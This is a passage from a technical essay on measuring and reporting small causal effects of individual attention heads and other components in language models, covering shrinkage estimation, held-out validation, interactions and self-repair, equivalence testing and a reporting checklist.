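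Stephens developed a widely used version of this idea, called adaptive shrinkage, in *False discovery rates* (2017). As *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Rate Estimation, Allowing For Unwanted Variation* (2017) describes it, the method needs only an estimate and a standard error for each unit. It assumes that the distribution of true effects has a single peak at zero, and approximates this distribution by a mixture of uniform distributions of different widths, with weights estimated from the data. For each effect, the method then gives a range of plausible values and a local false sign rate, which is the probability of getting the effect's sign wrong. For a small contribution, this rate is often more useful than the probability that the effect is exactly zero.

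Adaptive shrinkage can miss small effects. *Feature-specific inference for penalized regression using local false discovery rates* (2018) warns that when almost all effects are null, there is little information about the rest, and the fit often estimates every effect as zero even though some are not. This happens mainly when effects are weak or samples are small. A fit that finds no real effects is therefore poor evidence that there are none. The paper still describes adaptive shrinkage as generally safer than the alternative it was compared with.

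The results also depend on accurate standard errors. In *MixTwice* (2020), a study of antibody binding, one version of adaptive shrinkage found 76 peptides that differed between two groups of patients. Another version, which first adjusts the standard errors to avoid excess false discoveries, found 12 at the same nominal error rate. Standard errors are also unreliable in head scans that use few prompts per head.

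Two of the method's assumptions need checking before applying it to heads. The first is that the distribution of effects peaks at zero. Zeroing a head can do some damage regardless of the task, so the typical effect may be slightly positive, and the method would then pull every estimate towards the wrong value. The second is that the errors in the estimates are independent. If the prompts happen to make all the heads look helpful, a fit that assumes independence may treat this shared shift as a real effect of every head.

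### What held-out data cannot fix

Splitting and shrinkage deal only with errors that change from one set of prompts to another. If the method itself adds the same bias $b_c$ to the estimate for head $c$ on every set, as a gradient approximation does, the held-out estimate for the chosen head averages $\mu_{\hat{c}} + b_{\hat{c}}$, and choosing the largest estimate favours heads with a large bias. If no head has any effect, and the biases of 144 heads have a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the chosen head will show a spurious effect of about 0.05 nats, however many new prompts it is measured on. Shrinkage won't remove this effect either, because the split-half covariance counts variation in bias as variation in true effects.

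Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrate this in another field. In their simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could improve average employment, but standard methods, which use a predictive model to evaluate the assignments they choose, still reported gains of around 60%. Training a second model on separate data for the evaluation isn't enough, because both models can be wrong in the same direction. Bastani and colleagues note that splitting the data does work when the underlying estimates are unbiased. Exact ablation gives unbiased estimates for the intervention the code performs, which may not be the one the researcher intended.

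For example, Huang's faulty implementation zeroes the wrong 64 numbers. This is still a well-defined intervention, so it would have much the same effect on held-out prompts as on discovery prompts. Its top five heads would very likely replicate, even though they are the wrong ones. For the same reason, splitting the data can't show whether zeroing a head merely disturbs later layers.

A shared template causes a similar problem. In all of Huang's prompts, the word to copy is exactly four positions before the last token. A head that always attends four positions back would help on every prompt in both halves, even though it doesn't detect repeated words. Held-out prompts with lists of different lengths would reveal this, unlike a thousand more prompts with the same layout.

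If the copying prompts are all lists of words, they only support conclusions about copying lists of words, however varied the lists are. A head with a held-out effect of 0.03 nats on these prompts may have no effect on copying names in a story or code in a program, and testing that requires prompts of those kinds. The held-out set should therefore differ from the discovery set in whatever respect the conclusion is meant to generalise.

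## When the effects of single components do not add up

A precise, held-out estimate of a head's effect can be close to zero even though the model uses the head all the time. Ablating one component shows what the model loses while everything else still works, and the rest of the model may make up for the loss.

Suppose heads A and B can each do the same job, and we score the behaviour 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. As with the OR gate described earlier, removing either head alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing heads one at a time would therefore give each an effect of 0, although the two together have an effect of 1.

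When two heads act as an AND gate, the model needs both to produce the behaviour, so removing either one eliminates it and each appears to account for all of it. Their single effects add up to 2, but removing both heads reduces the behaviour by only 1.

### The Shapley value

Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint result among its contributors, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Remove the components one at a time in a random order, note how much the score falls when each one goes, and average over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the components in $S$ are intact, the Shapley value of component $c$, one of $C$ in total, is

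$$\phi_c = \sum_{S \not\ni c} \frac{|S|!\,(C-|S|-1)!}{C!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{c\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Two heads can be removed in only two orders. If either head is enough on its own, performance doesn't change at the first removal and drops by 1 at the second, so each head's average effect over the two orders is ½. If both heads are necessary, the drop comes at the first removal instead, and the averages are still ½.

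| | Either head is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each head | ½ | ½ |

Unlike single effects, Shapley values always add up to the joint effect. But two opposite mechanisms can have the same Shapley values, so it makes sense to report both Shapley values and single effects.

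Shapley values also measure something different from the effect of removing one component from the intact model. The formula gives every size of $S$ the same total weight, so in a model with 144 heads it evaluates each head with, on average, about half of the others missing. Much of the value therefore comes from badly damaged models that nobody would run. If ten heads are interchangeable, each gets 0.1, although the model could lose any nine of them without harm. An exact calculation for one of 144 heads would cover about $10^{43}$ sets, so in practice the value must be estimated by sampling orders at random.

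### Where interactions come from

The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

$$\sigma_{AB} = e_{AB} - e_A - e_B$$

The interaction between two heads is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one. If the output is 1 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails, the interaction is +1 when either head is enough and −1 when the model needs both. Some interactions come from the output measure rather than the heads. Suppose the model chooses between two words, the right one leads by 4 logits, and two heads each contribute 2 of those. Removing either head lowers the lead by 2 logits and removing both lowers it by 4, so the effects add up. But removing one head lowers the right word's log-probability by 0.11 nats, while removing both lowers it by 0.67, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The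 heads look partly redundant only because the model was nearly certain to begin with. The logit difference avoids this problem, so it is worth checking before looking for a mechanism.

Other interactions occur inside the model. If component A affects the output only through component B, removing A already removes what B would have added. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so removing one component changes how much the others affect the output. Later components can also write something different to the stream when an earlier one is removed.

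### Self-repair

Researchers call this last response self-repair. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found it in 2022 while working out which heads GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentences about John and Mary (the indirect-object task). When they removed the name movers, other heads copied the name instead. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that later attention layers added more to the answer after an earlier one was removed, and called this the Hydra effect.

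Rushing and Nanda made the most systematic study in 2024. As *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) sets out their measure, the change in the logit difference is roughly the loss of the head's direct effect plus the self-repair. With the signs used here,

$$\text{effect of ablation} \approx \text{direct effect} - \text{self-repair}$$

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. It can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that during fine-tuning on the indirect-object task, self-repair of one head grew steadily before shifting abruptly.

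Later work has measured where the repair comes from. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the gap between what those heads had directly contributed and what the output lost into three parts:

- Some heads normally push the predicted name down, and with less of a prediction to push against, they subtract less.
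- All the other heads and MLPs change their contributions, by an amount that can be positive or negative overall.
- The final normalisation changes.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the top ten retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of this, and the other components accounted for 0.51.

The amount of repair depended heavily on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits. In the model with 410 million parameters, repair came to about 0.55 logits, so the right name ended up slightly further ahead than before. A researcher relying on ablation alone would have concluded that these heads do nothing, or even do a little harm. In the model with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was still lost after repair. These results come from one task and mainly one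 family of models, though a second family showed the same trend. They are still a reason for caution about small effects in small models, where people run most of these experiments.

Rounding weights can trigger repair, as zeroing does. When Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smaller model to 4 bits, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

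### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the components that seem to compensate for the removed one were already counteracting it, and ablation only releases them.

To test this, they varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. Their models judged whether statements were true, and in each model one or two neurons, the core, carried a little over half of the verdict. They set the core to a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much a later neuron $r$ supported the verdict at each dose. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should give a flat line with a bend in it. They found something close to a straight line:

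$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the neuron is a counterweight, meaning that it pushes back harder as the core pushes harder. Of the 81 later directions tested across four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

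This is good evidence that counterweights exist and that much apparent repair is proportional to the missing signal. I'm less confident that counterweights explain all of the repair, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and other components may respond differently. The dose axis also helps explain why different replacements give different effects. A donor with the opposite answer sets the dose to −1, while the dose under zero or mean ablation depends on the prompt.

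Whether a small effect is an underestimate depends on which kind of repair occurs. In the earlier example, one head adds 0.50 to the right answer's lead, and a later head, called a counterweight, subtracts 0.45 in response. A backup, by contrast, does nothing until the first head is removed, and then adds 0.45.

| Removed | Lead with a counterweight | Lead with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.50 |
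| First head | 0 | 0.45 |
| Later head | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first head reduces the lead by 0.05 in both models. With a counterweight, this fairly measures the head's net support for the answer, since the intact model's lead is only 0.05. With a backup, the first head provides the intact model's whole lead of 0.50, so 0.05 greatly underestimates its contribution, though it is exactly what the model loses if only that head fails. The head's direct effect is 0.50 in both models, so measuring it can't distinguish them. Removing the pair can, because that reduces the lead by 0.05 with a counterweight and by 0.50 with a backup.

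### Regression on random ablations

Nobody can test every pair in a large model, let alone every larger set. Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, instead remove many components at random and fit a regression. Their method, component attribution, works as follows:

1. Ablate a random fraction $p$ of the components and record the output.
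2. Repeat this many times with new random sets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were missing.
4. Ablate new random sets and check how well the regression predicts the results.

The last step can fail, because a model with strong interactions need not follow any linear formula. The coefficients measure each component's average effect when a fraction $p$ of the others is also missing, so they are hard to interpret without knowing $p$. In the example with two interchangeable heads, removing A matters only if B is missing too, so A's coefficient is $p$. If the model instead needs both heads, removing A matters only if B is still there, so A's coefficient is $1-p$. As $p$ approaches 0, the coefficients approach the effects of removing each head alone. At $p = ½$ they equal the Shapley values of the two heads, though with more than two heads they generally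 don't.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a simpler version, which subtracts the average effect of the random sets without a component from the average for those with it. If components interact only in pairs, they show that the expected result is

$$e_c + p\sum_{c' \neq c}\sigma_{cc'}$$

or the single effect plus $p$ times all the component's interactions.

When random sets of components are ablated, every run provides information about every component, but it also contains noise from all the other ablated components. If $C$ components have effects that vary independently from prompt to prompt with standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $m$ runs the variance of each estimate is at least about $C\sigma^2/m$ when the ablation probability $p$ is small. Giving each component $m/C$ runs of its own would achieve about the same variance. For a weak head whose effects vary little,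 separate runs are better because they keep out the noise from the strong heads. Random sets are most useful for detecting interactions, or when there are too many components to test each one even once.

Yan and colleagues found interactions between pairs of heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. They say this contradicts earlier reports, including Shah and colleagues', that effects are close to linear. Both findings could be right, because a regression can predict the effects of random ablations well overall if most pairs don't interact, even when a few interact strongly.

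### Searching for sets

Another approach is to search directly for a set of components with a large joint effect. A greedy search repeatedly adds the component that most increases the joint effect. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used this method to find heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how often two letters occur in a prompt. They scored each set on how much of this response disappeared under ablation and how well patching could reproduce it. Ablating the sets they found, of 1 to 12 heads, removed 66–92% of the response, compared with 2–7% for random sets from the same layers. On letter counts not used in the search, ablating them still removed 61–84%.

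Eight heads chosen using only prompts with letters were also tested on a quite different task, in which the model had to judge which of two claims more reports supported. They lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets.

However, greedy search can miss important heads in the same cases where small single effects are misleading. If either of two heads is enough, ablating one alone gains nothing, so neither stands out as a first choice. If the model needs both, the search picks one, and adding the other then brings no further gain. Li, Khargonekar and Shen also cut the 384 heads to 48 before searching, first by direct attribution and then by single-head interventions, which would tend to exclude heads that matter only in combination.

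A gradient search can avoid some of this. Yan and colleagues' version gives each component a number between 0 and 1 and mixes its own activation with the donor's in that proportion. It adjusts all the numbers at once to increase the joint effect. A penalty gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1 and keeps the set of selected components small. A head's number can then rise while its backup is partly disabled.

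For attention heads, the benefit over simply taking the largest single effects was modest at first and grew with the size of the set. In GPT-2 medium, on a measure of gender bias, the results were:

| Method | Joint effect, 10% of heads | Joint effect, 40% of heads | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
| Gradient search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

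Ranking heads by their single effects falls 8% short of greedy search when choosing a tenth of the heads and 14% short when choosing four tenths. We would expect this if single effects were a decent guide to the strongest heads but a poorer guide to the rest. For MLP neurons, the gap between ranking and gradient search was much wider.

Searching over sets of heads makes the winner's curse worse, because GPT-2 small has only 144 heads but about $10^{19}$ different sets of 14. A set's joint effect therefore needs to be measured on prompts that were not used in the search.

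### Removing many weak heads together

If a researcher already suspects a group of heads, no search is necessary. Suppose each of $k$ heads has an effect $\mu$ and a standard error $s$, their effects add up, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The joint effect is then $k\mu$, and its distance from zero in standard errors is

$$\frac{\mu}{s}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

If 25 heads each have an effect one standard error from zero, none is detectable alone, but their joint effect is 5 standard errors from zero when their errors are independent. This falls to 2.7 when the errors have a correlation of 0.1, and to 1, the same as for a single head, when they are perfectly correlated. As with any selected set, the group has to be chosen on separate data and compared with layer-matched random controls.

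A joint ablation could also show whether the 25 nearly inert heads in Wang's copying experiment contribute a little all the time or act as backups. Removing them along with the five induction heads took away another third of the model's copying advantage. If only the 25 are removed, the loss should still be about a third if they contribute all the time, but very small if they are backups.

A large joint effect doesn't prove that heads interact, particularly if success means crossing a threshold. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose joint removal would give a target class a probability above 0.5. In the 50 sets with two or more heads, removing a single head never reached the target. For 4,484 of the 4,600 heads tested, removing the rest of the set without that head also fell short. The search had pruned each set until it could lose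 no more heads without falling below the threshold, so nearly every remaining head was bound to be necessary, even if the heads' small effects simply added up.

### What the AtP* check can rule out

For the largest models, even testing components one by one is infeasible. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Their method, AtP*, ranks components with an improved gradient approximation and patches only the highest-ranked ones exactly, so it may miss important components ranked lower.

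Their check for missed components patches random subsets of the remainder:

1. Set aside the components at the top of the list, for example the first 1,024.
2. Draw a random subset of the others, patch all of it at once, and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average of those with it.
4. Choose a size $\theta$ and test, for each component, the hypothesis that its effect is at least $\theta$ in either direction.
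5. Find the smallest $\theta$ for which the test rejects this hypothesis for every component.

The null hypothesis here is that an effect is large, rather than zero as is usual, so rejecting it is evidence that the effect is small. If a component's difference is 0.004 with a standard error of 0.003, the 99% upper bound is about $0.004 + 2.33 \times 0.003$, or 0.011. The bound for all the remaining components is the largest of their individual bounds, and it tightens as the number of subsets grows. In one of Kramár and colleagues' examples, the check identified fairly early the largest component that the ranking had missed. In another, where the ranking had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling.

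The bound assumes that interactions are small. Suppose a component has a single effect of 0.05, its interactions with the others add up to −1, and each subset contains 5% of the components. The expected difference is then $0.05 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0$, and the check could miss the component. Kramár and colleagues note that their test needs roughly normal data and that a bootstrap may be more reliable.

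More importantly for small contributions, the check limits the effect of each component but not the combined effect of the remainder. A thousand components with an effect of 0.005 nats each would satisfy a bound of 0.011 and could together have an effect of 5 nats. If either of two heads can produce the entire behaviour alone, both would satisfy any bound, because patching only one has no effect. Patching the whole remainder at once is a simple additional test, though helpful and harmful effects could still cancel.

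### Fourteen outputs against one stream

Even replacing all the components in a range of layers may not have the same effect as replacing their accumulated result. Mazaheri tested this on 60 pairs of prompts about the language of a passage, patching the last twelve tokens each time. The test measured the rate of donor answers, corrected for guessing as described earlier.

| What came from the donor | Effect | Accuracy on the original task |
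|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 42 | +0.425 (0.283 to 0.567) | 45% |
| All 14 attention and MLP outputs, layers 36 to 42 | +0.025 (−0.017 to 0.083) | 95% |
| Attention outputs, layers 36, 39 and 42 | −0.033 (−0.083 to 0.017) | 88% |
| MLP outputs, layers 36, 39 and 42 | −0.025 (−0.058 to 0.000) | 95% |

This is surprising at first, because the residual stream is a sum. If $h_{35}$ is the stream after layer 35 and $W$ is everything that the fourteen components add, then $h_{42} = h_{35} + W$. Patching the stream replaces both terms with the donor's, while patching the fourteen outputs replaces only $W$ and keeps the original prompt's $h_{35}$. The two patched streams therefore differ only in $h_{35}$, the part written by earlier layers.

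That earlier part doesn't seem to be enough either. When Mazaheri patched the stream at layer 33 or below and let the later layers run normally, the answer didn't change detectably. So this looks like the case where the model needs both parts and neither has a detectable effect alone.

Mazaheri gives a reason not to conclude that the model can do without these fourteen outputs. They come from a run with a different stream, so they may be inconsistent with the original prompt's earlier activations, and the model never produces such a mixture by itself. The mixture evidently didn't break the model, which still got 95% of the original answers right, compared with 97% before the patch. But later layers may have been unable to read the donor's language from it. The result also comes from one run with one set of donors, so it shows only that these fourteen outputs don't carry the answer over by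 themselves.

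## Judging and reporting a small effect

If a head still has an effect of 0.03 nats on held-out prompts, a researcher might claim that the effect is not zero, that the head contributes specifically to copying, or that it contributes enough to belong in an explanation of the behaviour. Each claim needs its own evidence. With enough prompts, even an effect of 0.001 nats is distinguishable from zero, though an effect that small means removing the head lowers the probability of the right word by only 0.1%. A head whose removal damages every task equally has a real effect on copying but is not specific to it.

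### Choosing a smallest effect of interest

To claim that an effect is large enough or too small to matter, a researcher needs a threshold, which statisticians call the smallest effect size of interest. The researcher has to set it before seeing the estimate, because otherwise they could easily pick a value that gives the answer they prefer.

A researcher can set the threshold as a fraction of the behaviour's size. If copying in GPT-2 small improves on guessing among the four words by 0.56 nats, a researcher looking for heads that account for at least 5% of that improvement would set the threshold at 0.028 nats. Huang's random heads have an average effect of 0.029 nats, just above this threshold, so the researcher might raise it.

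The margin can also come from variation that the researcher already tolerates. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe (small models that read information from activations) across ten language models. Its margin was ±0.03, twice an empirical tolerance of 0.015 for differences among the top three layers.

For replications, one option is to set the threshold at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Lakens (2017) does this in *Equivalence Tests* for a failed replication of a finding that exposure to organic food makes people judge others more harshly. For an experiment on an attention head, this threshold is about 1.5 times the standard error of the original estimate. If that standard error was 0.02 nats, the threshold would be about 0.03 nats.

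When there is no other basis for a threshold, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available resources can detect. This makes sense in psychology, where participants are expensive. It works badly for language models, because a program can generate 78,400 prompts, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.002 nats if the standard deviation is 0.2 nats. The threshold would then reflect the compute budget rather than the behaviour.

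### Testing whether an effect is negligible

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is negligible, since the experiment may have been too small to detect it. People often read it that way anyway. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the only evidence for this was a non-significant test.

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The standard version, two one-sided tests, takes a threshold $\Delta$ and tests two nulls, that the true effect is at least $\Delta$ and that it is at most $-\Delta$. With an estimate $\bar{e}$ and a standard error $s$, it rejects both at the 5% level if

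$$\frac{\bar{e} - \Delta}{s} \le -1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\bar{e} + \Delta}{s} \ge 1.645$$

This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided and the true effect can't be beyond both thresholds at once.

Here are three invented heads with a threshold of 0.05 nats, which is about a 5% cut in the probability of the right word.

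| Estimate (nats) | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.065 to 0.115 | 0.061 to 0.119 | Real and relevant |
| 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.012 to 0.028 | 0.010 to 0.030 | Real but negligible |
| 0.040 | 0.025 | −0.001 to 0.081 | −0.009 to 0.089 | Undecided |

The first head's 95% interval lies entirely above 0.05. The second head's effect is clearly not zero, but its 90% interval lies entirely inside ±0.05. The third head's estimated effect is twice the second's, but its true effect could be zero or large enough to matter, so the only useful next step is to run more prompts.

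Some results fall between these verdicts. An estimate of 0.060 with a standard error of 0.015 has a 95% interval from 0.031 to 0.089, so the effect is real but we don't know whether it is relevant. The usual pair of tests, one against zero and one for equivalence, would put this head in the same category as the first one, because both effects differ from zero and neither can be shown to be negligible. Isager and Fitzgerald's tutorial recommends three-sided testing, which tests whether the effect lies below, within or above the range of negligible values. The extra test doesn't raise the error rate, because the true effect can lie in only one of the three regions.

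If an effect is exactly zero, showing that it is negligible, meaning smaller than a chosen threshold, takes slightly more data than detecting an effect the size of that threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.2 nats and a threshold of 0.02, Lakens's formula gives about 856 prompts for 80% power, compared with 784 for detection. If the true effect is 0.01, the experiment needs about 2,500 prompts, because the effect is only 0.01 below the threshold.

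Some researchers report the tightest threshold their data would pass, $|\bar{e}| + 1.645\,s$, instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of what models can report about their own computation. The study had over 11,000 paired trials, so a test against chance was of little use because even an effect far too small to matter would have been statistically significant.

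*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as graders, calls such figures exclusion bounds and warns against treating them as proof of equivalence. One of its estimates was −0.088 standard deviations, and the data ruled out effects of 0.174 or more in either direction. Another bound was 0.427, which the study treats as inconclusive. Reporting the bound seems a good default when nobody set a threshold beforehand, because readers can compare it with their own. The bound for the third head in the table would be 0.081 nats.

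### Copying or general damage

To test whether the five strongest copying heads matter for copying in particular, Huang also ablated them on the addition problems. The effect on copying minus the effect on addition was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets of five heads. The middle 90% of the random sets ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, and the p-value was 0.078.

The five heads had an effect of 0.412 nats on copying and, by subtraction, 0.273 on addition. Random sets averaged 0.029 on copying and 0.018 on addition, so the selected heads had about 14 times the effect of random ones on copying and about 15 times on addition. Removing the selected heads seems to do a lot of damage in general, which fits with three of them being in the first layer.

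Huang then reran the experiment with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to run it once and report any result. The five heads still beat both kinds of control on held-out copying prompts, but the specificity fell to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274. Without that commitment, Huang could easily have published the first result as a trend, or tried other comparison tasks until one gave a p-value below 0.05.

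The rerun is good evidence that these heads are not unusually specific to copying. It is weaker evidence about whether they matter somewhat more for copying than for addition. Huang's p-value compares the five heads with other heads, so a true difference of 0.056 nats would not stand out no matter how many prompts one used. Testing whether the difference is zero would require an interval over prompts, which Huang doesn't give.

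Addition is also an awkward comparison task for GPT-2 small, because the model can't do it. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit of the right answer by 0.3 on both tasks. On a typical copying prompt, where the right word has a probability of 44%, this raises the loss by about 0.18 nats. On an addition problem, where the right answer has a probability close to zero, it raises the loss by about 0.30 nats. The same disruption therefore looks larger on addition, so the contrast may understate how specific the component is to copying. A comparison task on which the model gives the right answer a similar probability would avoid this.

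The same procedure did show specificity in DistilGPT2, where the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001) and the implied effect on addition was only 0.094.

Comparing the target task with only one other task can also miss damage elsewhere, so Quirke's selection rule compares it with several. Ablating five heads selected for adding and subtracting times in Qwen did 1.875 nats of damage on that task and at most 0.486 on any other. Thirteen of the study's 18 combinations of model and task had a cleanly selective set of heads.

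*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which studies a vision model, compares an ablation with a disturbance of the same size in the same place, as the random-direction control described earlier does. If the ablation has a larger effect than the control, the content of the removed activation matters. That content may serve other behaviours too, so a claim of specificity still requires tests on other tasks.

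### A large shift inside the model, a small one in the answer

The output measure also has to match the claim. A patch's effect on something inside the model may be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, as Mazaheri found in experiments on the language of a passage. Using the same 80 pairs of prompts, Mazaheri separately patched the whole residual stream, the attention output, and head 15's part of the attention output, all at layer 39. After each patch, Mazaheri measured an internal readout, the log rank of the donor's language among all tokens, and the answer margin, which is how far the model favoured the donor's answer over the other wrong answers.

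The three patches moved the readout by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63, which are within 12% of one another. Each patch typically raised the name of the donor's language in the ranking by a factor of more than 40. The three components are about equally important if judged by the readout alone.

Patching the residual stream, the attention output and head 15 had effects of 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35 on the answer margin, so the largest effect was 7.4 times the smallest. Patching the residual stream made the model switch to the donor's answer in 29 of the 80 pairs, compared with one pair for the attention output and none for head 15. The two measurements were only weakly correlated across individual trials, with a correlation of at most 0.27.

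A threshold for the readout can't replace a threshold for the answer. A shift of 1 in the readout came with a shift of 1.4 in the answer margin for the strongest component, but only about 0.2 for the weakest. One likely reason is that the residual stream contains everything the donor run had computed by that layer, while the readout reflects only the language's name.

Counting switched answers, like measuring accuracy, can miss a small effect. Patching the attention output switched only one answer but raised the margin significantly. For head 15, no answers switched in 80 pairs, but that is compatible with a true switch rate of up to about 4%, so it doesn't rule out a small effect.

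Quirke concludes that a patch has transferred a computation only if the patch changes which answer ranks first. That is reasonable for such a strong claim, but most small contributions would fail the test. For those, the margin or the log-probability of the answer is a better measure, and the claim should be only that the component shifts the model's preference by a stated amount.

### One reduction and two nulls

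All of these distinctions matter in an experiment by Aamir and Bin Adil. They removed a direction associated with giving in to a user's objection and counted how often the model reversed a correct answer on held-out questions. As with single heads, they decided in advance that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to be usable.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Reversals before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
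|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen-7B, the interval excludes zero, and the reduction is about 27% of the original rate. The share of conversations where the model withdrew its answer without giving another also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so greater evasiveness doesn't explain the reduction.

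The result for Qwen-1.5B is inconclusive. Aamir and Bin Adil say that removing the direction "moves nothing" in this model, but the interval includes −4.8, the estimate for the larger model. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, about one standard error. If the effect scaled with the original rate, a 27% reduction would be 6.5 points in Qwen-1.5B, just outside the interval, but the 27% is also very uncertain.

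This weakens another part of their argument. They use Qwen-1.5B as a negative control to show that removing a direction doesn't disturb the model's behaviour in some general way, but the control can't show this if its result is compatible with a reduction of almost six points. Removing random directions from Qwen-7B itself would be a more direct check.

Their conclusion is better supported for Llama. Its interval excludes a reduction of 4.8 points, as they point out, and the two estimates differ by about 2.5 standard errors. Leaving out the conversations where the model withdrew its answer gives an interval of −3.8 to +4.7, which still excludes a 4.8-point reduction. But a reduction of one or two points remains possible in Llama, and the true effect in Qwen-7B could also be that small. If two points were the smallest reduction of interest, the effect in Qwen-7B would be real, but it would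 be unclear whether it was large enough to matter, and both other results would be inconclusive.

Aamir and Bin Adil also conclude that removing a direction matters more when its AUROC is higher. With only three models, this is a guess worth testing. The direction with the lowest AUROC has the second-largest reduction, so the estimates fit this conclusion only if one treats both non-significant results as zero.

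None of these figures is the effect of a single component. The intervention removed the direction from the residual stream at three points in every layer, so it blocked whatever any head or MLP wrote along that direction. The 4.8 points could come from one strong head, many weak ones, or components that matter only in combination. The intervention also changed some of the models' first answers, so the estimate covers only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the direction.

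### What a report should contain

Méloux and colleagues note that researchers seldom report circuits with uncertainty estimates or any measure of stability. Readers need somewhat more than that to judge a small effect.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The component, the token positions, what replaces its activation, and how the code was checked |
| Output measure | The unit, the answer it refers to, and which sign means support |
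| Inputs and donors | Where the prompts come from, how many are independent, and how each gets its donors |
| Absolute effect | The average in the original unit, with an interval and the unit of resampling |
| Share of the total | Only if the total is well away from zero and doesn't depend on an arbitrary baseline |
| Number screened | All components, layers and output measures tried, including those dropped |
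| Selection rule | How the reported component was chosen, and whether the rule came before the data |
| Held-out result | The estimate on inputs that played no part in the choice |
| Controls and nulls | What the component was compared with, how many controls there were, and which tests it failed |

Publishing the estimates for all components also helps. Huang saved the effect of every head under each method and on each half of the prompts, so anyone who wants to use a different threshold or study the heads below the top five can start from those files.

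Here is how a report might describe a small effect of an invented head, the fourth in layer 9 of a model with 144 heads:

> We replaced the output of head 4 in layer 9 at the last token with its output on donor prompts that differed only in the word to copy. We had screened all 144 heads on 400 prompts and kept the 12 with the largest effects, a rule we fixed beforehand. We then tested this head on 2,400 new prompts, using sentence templates not used in the screen and four random donors per prompt. Patching it lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.036 nats (95% bootstrap interval over prompts 0.026 to 0.046, or 0.022 to 0.050 after correction for the 12 heads). Both intervals lie above 0.02 nats, which we had set as the smallest effect of interest. Patching the whole residual stream at the same position lowered the log-probability by 2.1 nats, so the head's effect is about 1.7%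 as large. Donors with the same word to copy but a different first word had an effect of 0.002 nats (−0.004 to 0.008). Two of the other 11 heads in the layer had larger effects, so we do not claim that this head is unusual. On subject-verb agreement, where the model is about equally confident, patching the head had an effect of 0.024 nats (0.012 to 0.036). The difference between the tasks is 0.012 nats (−0.003 to 0.027), so we do not claim that the head is specific to copying. We did not test whether other heads compensate for it.

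The only claim in the paragraph is that the effect is real and above the threshold. Most of the paragraph is information that would let a reader disagree, for example if they think 0.02 nats is too low a threshold.

### How much of this exploratory work needs

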